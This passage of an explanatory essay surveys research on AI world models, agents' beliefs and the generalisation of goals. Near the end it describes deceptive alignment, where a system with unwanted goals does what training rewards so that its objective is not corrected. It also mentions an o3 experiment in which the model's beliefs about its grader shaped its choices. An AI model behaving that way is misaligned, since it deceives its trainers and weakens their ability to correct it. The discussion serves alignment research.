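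People's beliefs also affect the feedback they give to AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of outputs or actions, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, point out that a rater's answer may depend on how capable she thinks the system is. For example, a short road along a cliff is better than a longer road inland only if the driver is good enough. Suppose the cliff road is worth +10 if the driver handles it well and −10 if not, and the inland road is worth 0. Two raters who agree on these values will still choose different roads if one gives the driver a 60% chance of success, which makes the cliff road worth 2 on average, and the other gives a 40% chance, which makes it worth −2.

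Dandekar and colleagues tested whether seeing a simulated self-driving car crash makes people prefer more cautious driving. Participants compared a faster and a more cautious clip in each of 15 pairs. Beforehand, some watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw no video. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more often than those who had seen good driving. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident in, so it doesn't establish how large the effect would be in ordinary feedback.

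A rater's false belief can lead to a worse system. Dandekar and colleagues trained agents that sometimes moved at random in a simulated grid with cliffs. When an agent moved at random half the time, it earned −7.36 on average if the simulated rater knew this, and −8.45 if the rater assumed the agent had perfect control. But when the agent moved at random only 10% of the time, the false belief led to a higher return, 3.11 compared with 1.47 for the correct belief.

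Sometimes people don't yet know what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing the rewards she gets. They first assume only that, as she learns, the average gap between her rewards and those from always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as she does by copying her last choice, but can't in general learn how much she likes anything else. If she orders the same dish every night, she may love it and dislike the others, or she may like them all equally, and watching her order it again won't show which is true.

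The observer can learn more if the person keeps making mistakes in a regular way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a person who follows the softmax rule, choosing each option with probability proportional to e^(β × R), where R is her current estimate of how much she likes that option and β is how consistently she picks what she likes. Suppose her estimates become accurate and she ends up watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. If β is 1, a thriller is worth log(60/30) = 0.69 more to her than a comedy and log(60/10) = 1.79 more than a documentary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions on how fast the person learns and how often she tries each option, the observer's total error in estimating these differences grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error per choice approaches zero.

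This result requires the observer to know β. If β were really 2, the same viewing record would imply differences in value half as large. The result also assumes that her true preferences stay fixed while she discovers them, and that the observer does not intervene. A real recommendation system chooses which films to show her, so it affects what she learns about her own tastes. If it stops offering documentaries because she has rarely chosen them, she may never find out that she would have liked them.

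## Whether agents can act well in new circumstances without revising their model

A recommendation system that never offers documentaries can keep its user satisfied without knowing whether she would like one. This gap matters only when something changes, for example when the system runs out of thrillers. If an agent did well after every such change, its success would be hard to explain unless it had an accurate model. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind make this idea precise, under conditions that few real agents meet.

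### What adapting to many changes requires

The first theorem concerns causal models, which specify which variables directly affect which others and how likely each value of a variable is given its causes. Causal models also predict the effects of interventions, unlike a record of correlations. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it has low regret across a large enough set of distribution shifts.

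In Richens and Everitt's setting, the agent makes a single decision. A shift sets a variable to a fixed value or alters it by a fixed rule, such as moving every object one metre to the left, and shifts can also be mixed at random. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't practise afterwards. The proof assumes that the decision doesn't affect the variables that matter to the agent's utility, which excludes most control tasks. It also assumes that no single policy is best in every environment. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without the first assumption.

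The estuary example shows how the proof works. The ferry is worth 10 in calm weather and 0 in a storm, and the bridge is worth 6. An observer who knows these values wants to find p, the probability of a storm when the wind is strong. The traveller hears that somebody will make the wind strong with probability q, and that otherwise the sea will certainly be calm. The ferry's expected value is then 10 × (1 − q × p). A traveller with no regret switches to the bridge when this falls to 6, which happens when q × p = 0.4. If she switches at q = 0.5, p must be 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

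The observer then repeats the test with light wind, this time mixed with a guaranteed storm. If the traveller switches at q = 2/3, the probability of a storm in light wind is 0.1. Setting the wind changes the chance of a storm, so wind is a cause of storms. The full proof works backwards in the same way, from the variables that directly affect utility to their causes, then to the causes of those.

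If a traveller tolerates some regret, her choices reveal p less precisely. If she accepts a loss of up to 0.5, she could switch anywhere between q = 0.44 and q = 0.56, so we can infer only that p is between 0.71 and 0.91. In general, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

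Cass, who keeps only a score for each option, can also adapt to a new climate, but she has to make some bad crossings first. The theorem concerns agents that do well without this practice. She could in principle have a separate score for every possible announcement about the wind, and an observer could then recover the probabilities from her choices. But the number of possible mixtures is unlimited, so she could not have tried them all. To fill in the missing scores correctly, she would need something that functioned as a model.

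The result also limits what any training method can achieve. A disease and a symptom can show the same correlation whichever one causes the other. A doctor who moves to a ward where a drug suppresses the symptom needs to know that the disease is still there. If the training data don't show which causes which, no method can guarantee good decisions on that ward.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. The 2026 paper studies agents that aren't told which shift has occurred, so they have to carry that information in memory.

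But the theorem does not show that an agent with high regret lacks a good model. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin had high regret by its designers' measure, though it could have had an excellent model of the level and a different goal.

### What reaching many goals requires

In the second theorem, the environment is fixed and the goal varies. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and with probabilities that don't change over time. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state, doesn't randomise, and achieves every goal with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences.

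If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can estimate it from the agent's policy alone with an error of at most

√(2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)))

The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals, both of which require trying the action many times. The first is to succeed at most r times, and the second is to succeed more than r times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. If the action works 80% of the time and the agent must try it 100 times, an agent that never errs will switch from the second goal to the first when r reaches about 80.

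With δ at 0.1, the bound gives these errors:

| Longest goal (n) | Largest error if P is 0.5 | Largest error if P is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

An agent that can handle longer goals must have a more accurate model. But even for goals of 101 steps, the error allowed for a 1% event is larger than 1%, so the agent could be unaware that the event happens. This requirement doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. They need to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is, and Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the probabilities from these agents' choices.

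The researchers also tested a recovery procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is true in the sense that a general agent's policy ends up containing a model, but model-free learning could still produce such an agent without anyone setting out to build that model. The researchers also say that their proof does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

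The theorem describes a policy at one time, but it also implies that an agent must revise its model to stay competent at the whole range of goals when the probabilities change. Suppose a door that used to open 80% of the time now opens 30% of the time. If the agent was competent at all the goals before the change and becomes competent again afterwards, an observer will recover different probabilities from its policy. The agent can't have changed only its option rankings, because its rankings across all the goals contain the model. By contrast, when Cass, who has a single goal, switches from the ferry to the bridge, an observer learns only that the ferry no longer scores above 6.

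### How much of a model the theorems establish

One objection is that it is too easy to have a model in this sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. A huge list of first moves, one for each goal, would satisfy the 2025 theorem just as well as a compact set of beliefs about doors would, but the two would respond differently to new evidence. If an agent with compact beliefs discovers the stiff door while pursuing one goal, it should immediately change its choices for every other goal that involves the door, whereas an agent with a list would have to relearn each entry.

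*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and can't see the whole state, provided δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the observer's two goals by tossing a coin, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also shows that choices between two sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster as goals get longer.

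He admits that the result for hidden states is odd. Even if every state looks the same, an optimal agent must know the probabilities, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can achieve such a goal without knowing that it has. After its first move, it can do as well as possible by wandering at random, since the goals have no deadline. If goals were defined by what the agent sees, or if delay were penalized, the agent might not need to know the underlying world.

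Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes something about the agent's average performance instead of requiring it to do well at every goal. For a convenient choice of one constant, his bound on the average error is about 1.7/√n plus 1.5 times the average regret, plus a small term. If the average regret is 2%, the regret term adds 0.03, however long the goals are. The earlier theorem has no such floor, but it assumes more about the agent.

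Nayebi also proves that recovery can fail when part of the state is hidden. Suppose an observer asks an agent only to bet for or against various events at even odds. The agent bets the same way whether it thinks an event is 60% or 90% likely, so the observer can't tell which from its bets. The observer can fix this by having the agent choose between each bet and lotteries with different chances of winning.

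Nayebi also has results about which histories an agent's memory must distinguish. Suppose an agent's memory treats two histories as the same, but an event is 80% likely after one and 20% likely after the other. If the histories are equally common, the agent wins half its bets on the event on average, however it bets, when it could have won 80% by telling the histories apart. An agent with low regret therefore can't have such a memory, but only if its tasks include that bet. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish things that its goals never test.

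*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to expect a general agent's world model to be accurate everywhere. A single poorly understood step can ruin a worst-case guarantee even if the agent rarely takes it. But a web task may depend entirely on one step, such as logging in. The paper therefore proposes certifying an agent's model only in the regions where it is accurate.

### Household agents that do not take in what they see

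The theorems imply that agents with poor models will do badly somewhere. *Seeing Isn't Believing*, by Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), describes how this happens in ALFWorld, a simulated household where language models do chores by reading and writing text. An agent looking for a knife reads that one is on the table in front of it, then reasons that it still needs to find a knife and searches elsewhere. Neglecting observations in this way was the main kind of failure.

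The researchers collected 100 cases from agents trained on examples or by reinforcement learning. At three points in each case, they added a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact and measured how strongly the model leaned towards each answer. Before its previous action, the agent had no clear view. After acting, but before seeing the result, it had a strong but false expectation. Seeing the result changed this expectation only slightly, and on average the agent still leaned towards the wrong answer. Wang, Leong and colleagues call this belief inertia. The wrong answers are more convincing because the question draws the model's attention to the fact, which might be expected to help it answer correctly.

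When the researchers added a true description of the situation to the prompt, the agents began to answer correctly and completed many more of the tasks. This suggests the agents could act on the right belief once they had it, so a belief-action gap was not the main problem in these cases. The description may also have helped by showing which fact mattered.

The proposed remedy is a routine called Estimate-Verify-Update. At each step, the agent writes down the result it expects from its last action, compares this with what it observes, and rewrites a short statement of its beliefs. The table gives success rates on types of tasks the agents had not trained on. VirtualHome is another household simulation, and ScienceWorld involves simple science experiments.

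| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning before each action | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on examples | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

The routine helped the small trained models much more than the large prompted one. DeepSeek gained more when it had not been reasoning before, roughly 4 to 8 points across the benchmarks. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from writing anything at all before acting. The published formula for the first step also includes the new observation as an input, so the agent's "expectation" may not be a real prediction. That would weaken the check that follows.

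### Revising a model outside the network

An agent can take in every observation and still be wrong about how its environment works. *EvoBelief*, by Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), addresses this by storing what the agent learns about its environment in two records outside the language model, whose weights never change. One describes the current situation and starts afresh with each task. The other persists between tasks and contains rules of the form "if C holds and the agent does A, then Y follows".

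In one example, a chemist agent expects a compound to survive up to 120 °C, but the compound decomposes at 100 °C. The failed prediction prompts EvoBelief to propose rival explanations, such as the temperature, the heating time or the vessel. Later tasks may test these by chance, or the agent may run an experiment if the answer would affect its next decision. A rule can guide decisions only after it has enough support from different tasks, objects and tests, and the event that suggested it is never enough alone. Counterexamples narrow or suspend the rule, and the system retires a rule that has no supporting evidence left.

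The main baseline, Frozen WM, uses the same language model to propose actions and predict their results, but no learned rule can affect its choices. WorldEvolver, an earlier system, also updates its knowledge of the environment as it runs. The table gives success rates for runs in which the part that chooses actions has no memory of past transitions.

| System | ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | ScienceWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 |
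|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen WM | 42.5% | 44.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| WorldEvolver | 35.1% | 61.9% | 52.2% | 65.6% |
| EvoBelief | 66.4% | 76.1% | 64.4% | 71.1% |

On ALFWorld, EvoBelief outscored Frozen WM by 23.9 percentage points with Claude and 31.3 with GPT-5.4. WorldEvolver achieved more than half of the GPT-5.4 gain. When every system also had a memory of past transitions, EvoBelief's lead over WorldEvolver fell to between 4 and 10 points. The comparison with Frozen WM also tests all of EvoBelief, including its ability to chain rules into plans, so it doesn't isolate the effect of revising beliefs.

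These two environments mostly behave as a language model would predict, so environments with surprises are a better test. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, the researchers changed the dynamics without warning, and EvoBelief revised its outdated rules and recovered. In a simulated reactor laboratory where agents had to discover quantitative laws, EvoBelief completed 83.3% of the normal tasks and 58.3% of the harder ones, while no baseline completed any.

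Like Bea, EvoBelief adapts by changing a belief while keeping the same goal. One corrected rule can also help with several tasks. For example, an agent that knows when the compound decomposes can choose better ways to make and analyse it.

### How a system takes in its training objective

A wrong rule in EvoBelief eventually leads to a failed prediction, but a badly chosen goal does not. Whether a system has the right goal depends on how it acquired that goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers a trained system that itself searches for actions that do well by some objective. Such a system can learn which objective training rewards in two ways. Training can change the system's weights until its own objective matches the rewarded one, or the system can infer the rewarded objective from its inputs and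 store it in its model of the world.

The first channel changes an outcome preference, and the second changes a belief. The belief's effect depends on what the system already wants. The system may want to achieve whatever objective it has identified, like an assistant whose fixed goal is to satisfy preferences it has to discover. Or it may want something else and do what training rewards only because it expects that training would otherwise alter its goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this second case deceptive alignment.

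Success through the second channel can limit change through the first. A system that knows what its trainers reward can earn nearly the best possible return despite having an unwanted objective, so training may stop before correcting that objective, much as it did with the simulated mice.

In Højmark and colleagues' experiment with o3, the model's beliefs about its grader strongly affected its choices. To find out why it cared about the grader, researchers would also have to change its beliefs about the effects of the grader's approval, for example by convincing it that its scores would no longer affect its training.

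### Whether capabilities or values carry further

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that as AI systems become able to work far outside their training, their abilities will carry over better than the goals their designers intended. An agent with false beliefs about bridges will build bridges that fall down, whatever it wants them for, and these failures give it evidence to correct its beliefs. It gets no similar correction for having goals its designers didn't intend, because it can pursue those goals successfully. His main analogy is human evolution, in which natural selection favored passing on genes but produced people who mostly want other things.

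The theorems support part of this argument. If two agents can reach the same wide range of goals in the same environment, the models recovered from them must both be close to the truth, and so close to each other. There is no matching result for the agents' preferences, because the theorem assumes that someone gives them each goal.

But agents correct their beliefs from observation less reliably than the argument suggests. The household agents kept looking for the knife after reading that it was on the table. Nayebi's results also imply that an agent may never correct a belief that its tasks don't test. To correct a belief, an agent needs a contrary observation, a reason to care about it and a way of revising the belief. EvoBelief's gains suggest that designers can supply the last of these, so this weakness may be temporary.

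Millidge (2024) argues in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* that judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about. For example, people can evaluate imaginary societies that they have no idea how to build. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about what people value, so they may learn human values early and fairly easily, while many practical skills require experience of the world.

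This answers part of Soares's case. A model that predicts text will make errors if it misunderstands human judgements, so its training data correct false beliefs about values. But this correction comes through Hubinger and colleagues' second channel, and accurate beliefs about what people want don't give a system the same goals. The broad misbehaviour that followed training on insecure code fits Millidge's claim that values generalise widely, but in that case the values were bad.

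An agent that judges familiar outcomes well may also choose badly when it searches for new ones. Suppose it overrates 1% of options, scoring each of these bad options above every good one. If it considers ten options and takes the highest-scoring one, it picks an overrated option about 10% of the time. If it considers a thousand, it almost always does. Its values and error rate are the same in both cases, but its greater ability to find options makes the errors matter. Equally common errors that lowered an option's score would do much less harm.

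In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes tries to reconcile the two positions. He emphasizes autonomous learning, in which a system works out which ideas make sense and builds on them without a human teacher. He sees something right in both arguments but mostly agrees with Soares about future systems that learn this way, and he discusses how designers might reduce the problem.

Both views could be right, because they make different comparisons. At any given time, an agent may be able to judge many outcomes that it can't bring about, as Millidge says. As it learns, it may also discover options that nobody considered when its values were formed, and experience will teach it how to carry them out but not whether it should. The CoinRun agents are only weak evidence for either view. Their skills carried over better than the intended goal, but they had no knowledge of human values to draw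 on.

A more informative experiment would start with a language model that handles familiar choices as its designers intend, then let it learn a new environment by itself, perhaps with a system like EvoBelief. There it could discover ways to achieve the stated goal that the designers would reject. At several stages, the researchers would measure its skill, its choices, and its predictions of what the designers would want. If its predictions became less accurate as its skill grew, its beliefs about human values would have lagged behind. If the predictions stayed accurate but it increasingly chose the rejected options, the fault would more likely be in its preferences, and Millidge's argument would fail at the step from knowing values to having them. If its predictions stayed accurate and it kept choosing as the designers intend, even among options unlike anything in its training, that would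 be evidence against Soares.
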